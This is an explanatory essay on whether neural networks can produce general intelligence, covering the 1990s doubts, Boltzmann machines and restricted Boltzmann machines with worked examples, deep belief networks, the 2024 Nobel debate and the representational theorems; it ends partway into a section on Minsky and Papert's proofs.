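# Can neural networks produce general intelligence? The doubts of the 1990s and the evidence since

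## The question, the terms and the doubts raised by the 1990s

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another over connections of adjustable strength. Programmers give it examples instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the outputs are close to the right ones. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from this kind of learning. In symbolic AI, its long-time rival, researchers build programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them.

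By the 1990s many researchers doubted that neural networks could ever lead to general intelligence. Today the best-known AI systems are neural networks, and a few scholars think these systems are already generally intelligent. Whether the doubters were wrong depends on exactly what they denied and on what "general intelligence" means. People have used the phrase for at least three things.

### How a neural network learns

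A unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength (the weight) of the connection that number came through, and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The units sit in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are called "hidden". Without the simple function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

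Training means finding good weights. With one layer, it is easy to see how much each weight contributed to a wrong answer. A weight in an earlier layer affects the answer only through other units, so its contribution is harder to work out. Backpropagation calculates it by starting from the error at the output and working backwards one layer at a time.

The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and this example leaves out the simple function. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.8. The hidden unit passes on 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.6 too low. The adjustment to each weight is a small fraction, say a tenth, of an amount that depends on how the weight affects the output. For the second weight, that amount is the shortfall times the signal that reached it, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The first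 weight affects the output only through the second, so its amount is the shortfall times the second weight times the input, 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48. The second weight therefore rises to 0.83 and the first to 0.548, and the same input gives about 0.455 instead of 0.4. Training a large network means repeatedly adjusting billions of weights in this way.

Google researchers proposed the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and similar models, in 2017. A transformer uses learned weights to determine how much information each position in a text takes from other positions, so the word "it" can take information from the noun it refers to. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, credits the design with making it easier to train networks on many processors at once.

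A language model is a network, nowadays usually a transformer, that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label them by hand. The model writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. For 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then give 408. The model uses everything it has written as input for its next prediction, so the steps work like scratch paper.

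### Three readings of general intelligence

General intelligence most often means competence at about human level over most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. By this measure, the AI systems of 2025 still lacked many core abilities.

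A few months later, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they graded the evidence in three tiers: adequate conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, then revolutionary discoveries. They held that the best language models already met the first two, and that few humans meet the last. AI improved in those months, but the disagreement probably comes more from the different standards each group set.

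*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out a deeper problem with defining general intelligence by breadth, which is that a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to meeting the definition and still lack what it was meant to capture.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) based a second reading on this complaint. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that measuring skill alone is not enough, because developers can reach any level of it by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. A fair comparison must therefore account for the knowledge a system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the test tasks differ from that experience.

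Chollet used the definition to answer AI researchers' long-standing complaint that critics stop counting an ability as thinking once a computer acquires it. He argued that playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person, since nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may play well without that general ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nothing in the program would carry over to much besides similar board games.

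An early definition of AGI, quoted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), already includes learning to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation, so the emphasis on learning was not added later to exclude machines. Chollet proposed to measure intelligence with a set of abstract visual puzzles, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than intelligence.

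On the third reading, general intelligence requires something like human understanding, not just the right outputs. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus defend a version of this view against Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and then sorted new photographs correctly. Few would conclude that the pigeons were reasoning abstractly. They also cite a comparison in which language models often rated news sources the same way human judges did, but remained confident when there was little evidence and the humans hesitated.

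The pigeons do show that a task can be done without the process a person would use. They are weaker evidence against a system that succeeds at thousands of dissimilar tasks, because it would need very many shortcuts or very general ones. Chen and colleagues, in Johnson's summary, think many of the qualities people associate with human cognition are not essential to general intelligence, so the two sides would still disagree even if they agreed on every test result.

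An imaginary machine shows how the readings differ. Chollet describes a program that is little more than an enormous table of situations, each stored with the right action. When something comes up, the program finds the nearest stored situation and takes the action listed there. With enough entries, he says, it would master any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, such as any video game. If the table were extended to cover everything a well-educated adult is likely to face, which goes beyond Chollet's example, it would do well on breadth. It would even handle many unfamiliar cases, provided they were close to stored ones. But it would fail on efficiency, because it would need a great many new entries to play a card game invented that morning, while a person can play passably after a few rounds. It also seems odd to say that the program understands the games it wins.

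Nobody could build a table of that size, which is some reason to suspect that a real network of limited size with the same record would be doing more than looking things up. How much more is an empirical question. The readings can also disagree in the other direction. A bright ten-year-old learns new games quickly and understands a good deal, but falls well short of a well-educated adult.

### Three claims about neural networks

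"Neural networks can produce general intelligence" can also mean several things, and people slide between them:

1. Some neural network could be generally intelligent.
2. The present ways of training networks lead to one that is.
3. Scaling alone (bigger networks, more data, more computing power) gets there.

Each claim on the list implies those above it, but not those below it. Evidence that scaling has stalled would therefore leave open whether a better training method could produce general intelligence.

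Surprisingly few people denied that neural networks could ever produce general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, the most cited doubter, accepted the possibility in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He wrote that one huge network could learn everything by itself "in principle", since human brains came out of one great learning search. His objection was that this search took evolution a billion years and the lives of an enormous number of ancestors.

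In 2019, Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time generalized only to cases close to their training data, much as the table does. He accepted that methods derived from them might one day generalize more widely, but said that beating people at another video game would not show that they did.

The belief that neural networks would do better at larger scale dates back to at least 1988, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a programme on neural networks. Fields, its deputy director of research, called it a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones had done little on small problems. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes his admission: "The theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement".

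### From the perceptron to the 1990s

Neural networks are as old as the field of AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine that the US military paid for. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems on what single-layer machines like Rosenblatt's cannot recognize. Adding layers would remove these limits, but researchers still had to find a way to train the added layers.

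Money and attention moved to symbolic AI, and by the 1980s networks had vanished from the AI textbooks. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* describes a combination of causes, though the book is often blamed. DARPA's 1988 study described the agency as largely abandoning networks after the book in favour of symbolic AI, which seemed more promising. The Open University notes that the cuts of the early 1970s hit almost every kind of AI that relied on US government funds. Minsky pointed to the hardware of the time, which had too little memory and computing power for networks, while symbolic programs were making quick progress.

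Olazaran, a sociologist of science, argued more generally that evidence never closes a scientific controversy by itself, and that allies, funding and rhetoric always help. If he is right, we can infer little about whether neural networks could work from their low standing in 1975 or their high standing later.

Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. A conference in San Diego the next year drew 1,500 people, and by 1989 the new International Neural Network Society had 3,500 members. Olazaran reports that a DARPA study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million for 28 months.

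The 1990s were only partly a second collapse for neural networks. AI as a whole lost favour after the market for expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) collapsed, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Many researchers from both camps turned to probabilistic methods, such as Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which link beliefs to observations and update those beliefs as data arrive. Students still learned about neural networks in ordinary courses, and from 1996 commercial machines used them to read the figures on bank cheques. But the standard AI textbook of the time gave them one chapter in 27, and according to Communications of the ACM they remained marginal until the 2010s.

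### Minsky's essay and the five doubts

In an essay that *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991, Minsky wrote that he thought the symbolic and connectionist camps had made the same mistake of wanting a single neat principle, as in physics.

He criticized symbolic AI at least as harshly as he criticized networks. A rule applies only when a situation matches it exactly, and everyday situations often match only approximately. Programmers can add a rule for each exception, but the more rules there are, the more often they interact unexpectedly. He used this to explain why engineers could build robots for factories but not for housework. Networks handled approximate matches well. They did badly at anything that needs a sequence of steps, because they lacked the short-term memory to set one sub-problem aside and come back to it. He wanted systems with many specialized parts, some connectionist and some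 symbolic, and other parts to manage them.

Olazaran identified three positions that people who studied networks closely held by the end of the 1980s: moderate connectionism, radical connectionism, and what he called implementationism. The implementationists, among them the psychologist Donald Broadbent and the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, held that networks show at most how a brain might carry out symbol processing. On that view, a successful network would not show that connectionism was right.

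The doubts themselves come to five.

1. Networks cannot be trained at scale. Minsky complained that most publications showed off small successes without asking how the difficulty grows with size, and he expected uniform networks to fail at some point, though he admitted that this point might lie far enough off not to matter. There was a technical worry as well: backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a further factor at every layer, and if each factor is a quarter, ten layers leave less than a millionth of it for the earliest weights.

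2. Networks cannot combine concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn pressed this one hardest, on the ground that whoever can think "Mary loves John" can also think "John loves Mary", and that nothing in a network guarantees as much. Minsky's version was about scenes and sentences, where a network that recognizes an object by itself may fail to find it among others, unless something assigns each feature to the right object.

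3. Each network does only one task. Minsky wrote that a trained network can do only what it has learned to do, and that making it recognize a different class of patterns would in general mean changing all its weights. An ordinary computer, by contrast, just loads another program.

4. Networks lack a model of the world. Minsky found them far weaker than symbolic programs at reasoning about causes and goals, and many who worked on language thought that no program could parse a sentence without background knowledge. Communications of the ACM recalls the classroom example: to read "time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" correctly, a program has to know that there are fruit flies and no time flies.

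5. Networks cannot learn new things as people do. People get better by experimenting, reading and going to school, and Minsky saw in 1990 that networks learned a little without showing much sign of becoming smart. By then psychologists had also reported that training a network on something new could wipe out what it had learned before.

Not every sceptic of the AI of the day held all five. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, thought a machine could behave intelligently by reacting directly to its surroundings, as insects do, instead of first building a model of them and using it to plan.

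The doubts also differ in what evidence would answer them. A single large network that trains successfully and does many jobs would answer the doubts about scale and about networks being limited to one task each, however it works internally. The claim that networks cannot combine concepts is harder to test, because the training data may already contain the combination being tested. Testing the claim that they lack a world model may require examining their internal workings. To judge whether a network learns as people do, one has to know how much data it was trained on, because a high score on a familiar exam is almost no evidence by itself.

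## Boltzmann machines: how they learn, what they achieved and why they were overtaken

A Boltzmann machine is a neural network whose units switch on and off partly at random. Training adjusts the connections until the patterns the network produces by itself occur about as often as they do in the data.

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of the physicist John Hopfield, developed the Boltzmann machine with colleagues between 1983 and 1985, starting from a network that Hopfield had published in 1982. They had AI in mind from the beginning. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, argued that some aspects of intelligent behaviour need enormous computing power, and that a massively parallel machine was the most plausible way to supply it. But for most of the next twenty years the Boltzmann machine supported the sceptics' case more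 than the connectionists', because it could learn in principle but was far too slow in practice.

### Energy and chance

In a Hopfield network every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and every connection has the same weight in both directions. A unit adds up the weights of its connections to the units that are on. It turns on if the total is positive and off if the total is negative. Hopfield showed that a number he called the energy never rises while the units follow this rule, so the network must eventually stop changing. He used the patterns it settles into as memories. If the network starts from a misspelled word, it settles into the nearest stored pattern, correcting the spelling.

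Hinton and Sejnowski wanted to use such a network to interpret what a camera or an eye takes in. Hinton's Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), gives the example of a line drawing of a cube, which people can see in two ways. Visible units hold the lines of the drawing, hidden units stand for possible edges in three dimensions, and the energy measures how bad an interpretation is. Settling into the nearest resting pattern is a fault here, because that pattern may be a poor interpretation. Randomness lets the network escape from it.

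Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, kept Hopfield's energy. With a bias for each unit, it is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ bᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j (the first sum counts each pair once), and the bias bᵢ sets how readily unit i turns on by itself. A positive weight lowers the energy when both its units are on.

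They changed the switching rule. A unit now turns on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔE/T))

where ΔE is the drop in energy from turning it on, which equals its bias plus the weights from all the units that are on. T is a "temperature" that sets how much chance matters. If the drop is 2, the unit turns on 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, only 62% of the time at a temperature of 4, and practically always at a temperature of a quarter. Close to zero the rule becomes Hopfield's. The usual procedure is to start hot and cool slowly, as a metalworker does in annealing, so that the network finds the broad valleys of low energy before it settles into one.

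A network that runs for long enough at one temperature T reaches thermal equilibrium. The units keep switching on and off, but the share of time the network spends in each pattern stops changing and no longer depends on where the network started. For a pattern with energy E, that share is proportional to e^(−E/T), a formula known as the Boltzmann distribution. The weights and biases are therefore a compact way to store a probability for every pattern the units can form.

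### The learning rule

Training compares two measurements. For the first, the program holds ("clamps") the visible units at a pattern from the data, lets the hidden units settle, and records how often units i and j are on together. For the second, it lets all the units run freely and records the same thing. Then it changes each weight by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the frequency with the data clamped, p′ᵢⱼ is the frequency running free, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. The connection gets stronger if its units are on together more often with the data than without. It gets weaker in the opposite case, and stops changing once the two frequencies agree. Hinton compares the two phases to waking and dreaming.

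This rule works because it adjusts each weight in the direction that raises the log-probability of the data. At a temperature of 1, the logarithm of a pattern's probability is −E minus the logarithm of Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible patterns. A slight increase in wᵢⱼ raises −E only in patterns where units i and j are both on, so −E, averaged over the data, rises at the rate pᵢⱼ. The logarithm of Z rises at the rate p′ᵢⱼ, which is how often both units are on when the network runs freely. The slope of the data's average log-probability with respect to wᵢⱼ is therefore pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ.

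This was a surprise in 1985, when, as Ackley and colleagues noted, many people, particularly in AI, believed no such algorithm existed. When a network with hidden units makes an error, it seems impossible to tell which connections caused it. Backpropagation identifies them by working backwards from the output. The Boltzmann rule improves the whole network without sending anything backwards, changing each weight using only the behaviour of the two units it joins. Hinton's *Boltzmann Machines*, the abstract of a talk to the American Physical Society, describes the algorithm as a proof of principle that networks with hidden units can learn from local information alone.

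### A machine with two units

The smallest useful example has two units, neither of them hidden, and needs no random sampling because there are only four patterns to sum over. Suppose a café owner notes what ten customers buy. Four buy coffee and cake, two buy only coffee, one buys only cake, and three buy neither. Unit 1 stands for coffee and unit 2 for cake, and the temperature is 1.

Training can start with the weight and both biases at zero. All four patterns then have energy 0 and probability 0.25, so the free-running machine has both units on 25% of the time, compared with 40% in the data. With ε set to 1, the weight rises by 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The coffee bias rises by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the cake bias stays at zero because the cake unit is on half the time in both the data and the machine. After a few hundred more steps, the machine's frequencies match the data.

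We can also calculate the end point directly. The pattern with both units off has energy 0 and probability 0.3, so we can compare the other patterns with it. "Coffee only" must be 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 as likely, so the coffee bias is ln(2/3), or about −0.41. "Cake only" must be 1/3 as likely, so the cake bias is ln(1/3), or about −1.10. "Both" must be 4/3 as likely, but the two biases alone would make it only 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 as likely. The weight must raise this by a factor of 6, so it is ln 6, or about 1.79.

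| Pattern | Customers | Energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and cake | 4 | −0.288 | 0.40 |
| Coffee only | 2 | 0.405 | 0.20 |
| Cake only | 1 | 1.099 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 0.30 |

To find how likely a coffee drinker is to buy cake, we clamp unit 1 on and let unit 2 run. Unit 2's input is ln 6 + ln(1/3) = ln 2, so it turns on with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. This matches the data, where four of the six coffee drinkers bought cake. Clamping unit 1 off gives 1/4, which also matches the data.

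So far the machine has only stored the table in the owner's notebook, because it has three adjustable numbers and the table has three independent frequencies. A menu of 30 items allows over a billion possible orders, most of which the owner will never see, and the machine has only 465 weights and biases. It has to give the unseen orders probabilities from the pairings it has learned, which is a modest form of generalization.

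### Hidden units and the results of 1985

Weights between pairs of visible units can miss much of the structure in data. Suppose three visible units obey the rule that an even number of them must be on. The allowed patterns are all off and the three patterns with exactly two on. Across these four patterns, any two units show every combination of states equally often, so weights between pairs cannot capture the rule. Ackley and colleagues gave this as a case where a hidden unit is needed. One hidden unit is enough if the energy is (n − 2h)², where n is the number of visible units that are on and h is the state of the hidden unit. The energy can reach 0 when n is 0 or 2 but is always at least 1 when n is 1 or 3, and the expression expands into only biases and pairwise terms.

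The paper used "encoder" problems to test the harder question of whether a network would find such uses for its hidden units by itself. In these problems, two groups of visible units are connected only through a small group of hidden units. In each training pattern, only one unit in the first group and its partner in the second are on. With four units in each group and two hidden units, the network starts with all weights at zero and has to learn a different two-digit binary code for each of the four patterns. Both groups have to use the same code.

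The network solved this in all 250 trials. The median trial took 110 learning cycles and the longest took 1,810. With a third hidden unit, one more than it needed, it went on to spread the codes out until every pair differed by at least two digits. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 trials and seven codes in the rest. The largest version had 40 units in each group and ten hidden units, and it completed patterns correctly 98.6% of the time.

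These are toy problems, chosen because the best answer was known in advance. They show that a network can develop its own internal codes without a programmer specifying what the hidden units should mean, which many people had doubted. They also show that learning took a lot of computation. In the smallest problem, a network of ten units settled 16 times in each learning cycle, so the median solution took about 1,760 settlings.

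### Why large machines stall

The exact calculation for the café worked because there were only four patterns. A network of n units has 2ⁿ patterns, so each extra unit doubles the work. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 visible units, and the number of possible images has 237 digits. No computer can calculate Z by summing over that many patterns, so the program has to run the network and estimate probabilities by counting.

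Counting is slow because the network must first reach equilibrium, and learning makes that harder. While the weights are small, units switch easily and the network moves quickly between patterns. Training makes the weights grow, which creates deep valleys of low energy separated by high barriers. Since only one unit switches at a time, the network must pass through improbable patterns to get from one valley to another. At a temperature of 1, a pattern 10 units of energy above a valley floor is about 22,000 times less likely than the floor. The network may therefore stay in one valley for the whole measurement and give a badly wrong value for p′ᵢⱼ. The clamped phase has the same problem, because the hidden units also act on one another. Each weight change also depends on the small difference between two noisy estimates, so if the measurements are cut short, the noise can be larger than the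 difference.

Hinton's introductory article *Boltzmann Machines* (2007) describes learning as very slow in networks with many layers. This doesn't contradict the proof that the learning rule works, because the proof assumes that the network reaches equilibrium, and large networks took too long to do so. Minsky complained that advocates of neural networks in general seldom asked how the difficulty grew with size. His complaint was fair here, although Ackley and colleagues did say in their introduction that the algorithm was very slow.

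### Restricted machines and the shortcut

The remedy was to keep only the connections between the layer of visible units and the layer of hidden units, which makes the network a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). Paul Smolensky had described such a network in 1986 under the name Harmonium. Hinton says he realized seventeen years after the original work that the restriction allows much faster learning.

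With the data clamped, no hidden unit in an RBM affects any other, so the program can set them all at once and the hidden layer is at equilibrium after a single step. The free-running phase remains slow, since the two layers have to update each other back and forth many times. Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, stops almost immediately:

1. Put a data pattern on the visible units.
2. Set all the hidden units, and record which pairs are on together.
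3. Set all the visible units from the hidden ones, which gives a "reconstruction" of the data.
4. Set the hidden units again and record the pairs again.
5. Change each weight in proportion to the first record minus the second.

If the reconstruction tends to drift away from the data, the network gives too much probability to nearby patterns, and the update corrects this. The direction of the drift can be detected before the network reaches equilibrium. However, the rule no longer follows the true slope exactly, and it may miss low-energy valleys far from any training pattern because a single step does not reach them.

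Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, called the method efficient enough to be practical, but found that it fails when applied directly to a deep network with different weights in every layer. They instead trained the layers one at a time. They trained one RBM on the data and froze its weights. The hidden patterns it produced became the data for a second RBM, whose hidden patterns became the data for a third. The first layer captures regularities among pixels, and each later layer captures regularities among those found by the layer before it. They named the resulting stack a deep belief network.

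They also proved that each new layer improves or leaves unchanged a lower bound on the probability the network gives to the data, provided each RBM learns by the exact rule. They acknowledged that this guarantee does not hold for contrastive divergence, but used the method anyway because it works well and is much faster.

### Digits and speech

The test was MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, of which 60,000 are for training. The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Training it one layer at a time took a few hours per layer on an ordinary processor of the time and gave an error rate of 2.49%. A slower procedure then adjusted all the layers together and reduced the error rate to 1.25%, after about a week of training in total.

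The network's 1.25% error rate beat every published rival on the version of the task where programs get no information about which pixels are neighbours. Support vector machines, a leading statistical method of the period, got 1.4% wrong, and the best networks trained by backpropagation alone got about 1.5% wrong. The lead over support vector machines was 15 images out of 10,000, which is smaller than the variation in the network's own results. Its error rate ranged from 1.12% to 1.31% when Hinton and colleagues left it running for six more weeks. Networks trained by backpropagation with built-in knowledge of images were already ahead, at 0.95%, or 0.4% with artificially distorted extra examples.

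The result mattered mainly because a deep, densely connected network had been trained successfully at all. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recalls in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) that training such networks had seemed out of reach to many researchers. Hinton (2005) began his series of algorithms with one that had difficulty learning more than a few thousand parameters, and ended it with one that handled 1.7 million connections.

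The network could also run in reverse. When the label "4" was held on, it generated images of fours in many different handwriting styles. Hinton and colleagues described this as looking into the network's mind, and wrote that they did not mean "mind" as a metaphor. They proposed that a mental state is the state of an imaginary outside world in which the internal representation would be accurate perception. Even if one accepts that definition, this network's world was small, containing only ten digits, already cut out and centred.

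Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced the deep Boltzmann machine in *Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2009). It keeps the connections two-way in every layer, so higher layers can influence how lower ones process an ambiguous image. Their model lowered the error rate in digit recognition to 0.95% without information about which pixels were neighbours. But passing signals in both directions made processing each image some 25 to 50 times slower than a single pass through the layers, which limited the model's use on large datasets.

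The method's first commercial success was in speech recognition. In 2009 two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, used a stack of RBMs to recognize phones, the individual sounds of speech. *Deep Belief Networks for Phone Recognition*, which they wrote with Hinton, reported an error rate of 23.0% on a standard set of recorded sentences, lower than existing methods had achieved. Hinton recalls that his students then joined leading speech groups, and that in 2012 Google began using systems based on stacked RBMs, which significantly improved speech recognition on Android phones. RBMs were also part of the combination of methods that won Netflix's competition for predicting which films its customers would like.

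### Starting weights, and how researchers learned to do without them

In these speech systems, the stack of RBMs supplied only the starting weights for an ordinary neural network. After training the stack, engineers made its connections run one way, from input to output, added a final layer for the answers, and trained the whole network by backpropagation.

Good starting weights help for two reasons. First, with random weights, the early layers turn the input into something close to noise, and the error signal that could improve them fades as it travels back through the network. After pre-training, these layers already respond to real features such as strokes, and backpropagation only needs to adjust them. Second, a label identifying one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits of information, while the image carries far more. A network that first learns to model images gets most of its guidance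 from the images and is less likely to memorize the labels.

Within a few years researchers had removed the need for this pre-training. The traditional S-shaped function in each unit has a slope of at most a quarter, which shrinks the error signal layer by layer. The rectifier, which turns negative sums into zero, has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is on. Random starting weights also turned out to work well if their size suits the number of inputs, because the signal then keeps a similar strength from layer to layer. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio found that deep networks with rectifiers could reach their best performance without unsupervised pre-training, given large labelled datasets. Graphics processors made it practical to train on such datasets, and in 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet won the ImageNet competition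 without RBMs.

Vinod Nair and Hinton had promoted the rectifier in 2010 as a way of improving RBMs, but it helped to make them unnecessary.

### The Nobel Prize and the argument about credit

In 2024 Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". In his lecture, Hinton called RBMs "historical enzymes". An enzyme speeds up a chemical change without becoming part of the product. He said RBMs got researchers from thinking that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and after that nobody needed RBMs. He remains hopeful about one idea from Boltzmann machines, that the brain may use sleep to unlearn.

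The philosopher Peter Ludlow thinks the prize misled the public. His *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* argues that Boltzmann machines play no real role in today's language models, which rely on transformers and backpropagation and no longer use purely local learning because it was too slow. He also considers the idea less original than the prize implies. Philosophers and psychologists from Hobbes to William James had held that things experienced together become linked in the mind, and in 1949 Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for this in neurons. Nobel Prize Outreach's official summary, *Geoffrey Hinton*, says the machine became significant "for example, for classifying and creating images". Ludlow complains that such wording leaves readers to assume a link with ChatGPT.

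Ludlow is right about the engineering, and neither Hinton nor the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences disputes this. The Academy calls the original machine "initially of limited use" and notes that other methods later replaced RBM pre-training. Ludlow's case against originality is weaker. In his summary of the learning rule, neurons that don't fire together "unwire from each other". Under the actual rule, the connection between two units stays the same if they are never on together, with or without data. It weakens if they are on together more often when the network runs freely than when it is given data. Ludlow describes this free-running term correctly a few lines earlier. It is the part of the rule that lets hidden units learn, and it does not appear in Hobbes or Hebb.

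Boltzmann machines are also loosely connected to today's language models. Hinton's group first trained a network to model unlabelled data and then adjusted it for a particular task. The makers of GPT followed the same order, and the P in the name stands for "pre-trained", though their networks learn by predicting text and use backpropagation throughout. Language models also turn their scores into probabilities with a formula of the same form as Boltzmann's, including a "temperature". Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that the update rule of a modernized Hopfield network is equivalent to the attention step in a transformer. People noticed this mathematical relationship after transformers had been developed, so it doesn't show that transformers descend from Hopfield's work.

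### Boltzmann machines today

Boltzmann machines are still used mainly where researchers need probabilities over on-off patterns, with physics the clearest example. In 2017 Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer used an RBM to represent the state of many interacting quantum particles. Describing that state directly takes a list of numbers that doubles in length with each added particle. Others have since studied how efficient the RBM representation is. Biologists have used RBMs to predict which molecules will provoke an immune response.

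Other groups are trying to speed up sampling with new hardware. Ackley and colleagues had already complained in 1985 about simulating a parallel machine on a computer that does one thing at a time. In 2025 the company Extropic, in *An Efficient Probabilistic Hardware Architecture for Diffusion-Like Models*, proposed chips whose circuits switch at random, as the units of a Boltzmann machine do. It projected that the chips could match graphics processors on a small, simple image benchmark with about a ten-thousandth of the energy. Because a single Boltzmann machine becomes harder to sample as it becomes more expressive, the design links several simpler ones in a chain.

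Quantum Boltzmann machines add terms to the energy that have no classical counterpart. Mohammad Amin and colleagues proposed one version in 2018. They found that the simple learning rule no longer applies exactly, so they trained the machine using an approximation. A wider family of energy-based models still scores whole configurations but drops the binary units. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes transformers that give each possible answer an energy and improve an answer by lowering its energy. The paper's tests suggested that these models improve faster with scale than ordinary transformers, but the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

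### What the theorems prove

Nicolas Le Roux and Yoshua Bengio proved in 2008 that an RBM with enough hidden units can approximate any probability distribution over on-off patterns as closely as one likes. This supports connectionism less than it seems to, because the proof works by adding hidden units one at a time, each of which raises the probability of one particular pattern. The resulting network is very nearly the giant lookup table that Chollet imagined, with a hidden unit for each entry.

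Ackley and colleagues had shown by counting parameters that a network without that many units cannot model every distribution perfectly. Twenty visible and twenty hidden units have at most 820 weights and biases, while the visible units can form over a million patterns, each with its own probability. A network of reasonable size can therefore succeed only if the world has regularities and the hidden units capture them. No theorem about what an RBM can represent establishes whether training will find those regularities.

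Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that RBMs can be hard to use even when their weights are known. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can estimate the probability of any pattern under any RBM, even to within a factor that grows exponentially with the number of units. Under a similar assumption, no efficient algorithm can produce samples reliably close to the right distribution for every RBM, so there is no general way to make sampling fast, at least on ordinary computers. These results concern the worst case, and the hard examples have large weights. The RBMs people actually train may still be manageable, and the digit network suggests that some are.

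Neither the theorems nor the experiments point to general intelligence. The networks learned short codes, digits, speech sounds and film ratings, usually one kind of data per network. They matter mainly for the doubt about training at scale, because they raised the limit from dozens of units to millions of weights and led people to try larger networks. Hinton and colleagues estimated that their digit network had about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and suggested that much bigger networks might be needed to match people at recognizing shapes.

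In their 1985 paper, the inventors also rejected the belief that a general connectionist learning rule would make the rule-based models of symbolic AI unnecessary. They thought that someone would eventually have to bridge the gap between networks of simple units and the manipulation of symbols.

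## What mathematical proofs and arguments from principle show

The theorems about RBMs showed what a network could represent, but not what training would find. Theorems about other networks leave the same gap, and both sides of the argument have tended to ignore it. A proof may concern whether any setting of the weights would do a task, how many steps a network needs to do it, or whether training can find the weights with a feasible amount of data and time.

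Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted the best-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit each one depends on. Surprisingly many depend on a limit on what networks can learn, including some that seem to make a much stronger claim. For example, people who argue that language models have no model of the world rarely try to show that no network could have one.

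### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons* proves theorems about a narrower class of machine than the book's reputation suggests. The machine has a grid of points, a set of detectors that each respond to part of the grid, and one output unit that turns on if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs passes a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights in that sum. Some of the theorems limit each detector to a small patch of the grid, and others limit it to a fixed number of points. Without such a limit, the question of what the machine can compute would be trivial, because a designer could build the answer into a detector that covered the whole grid.

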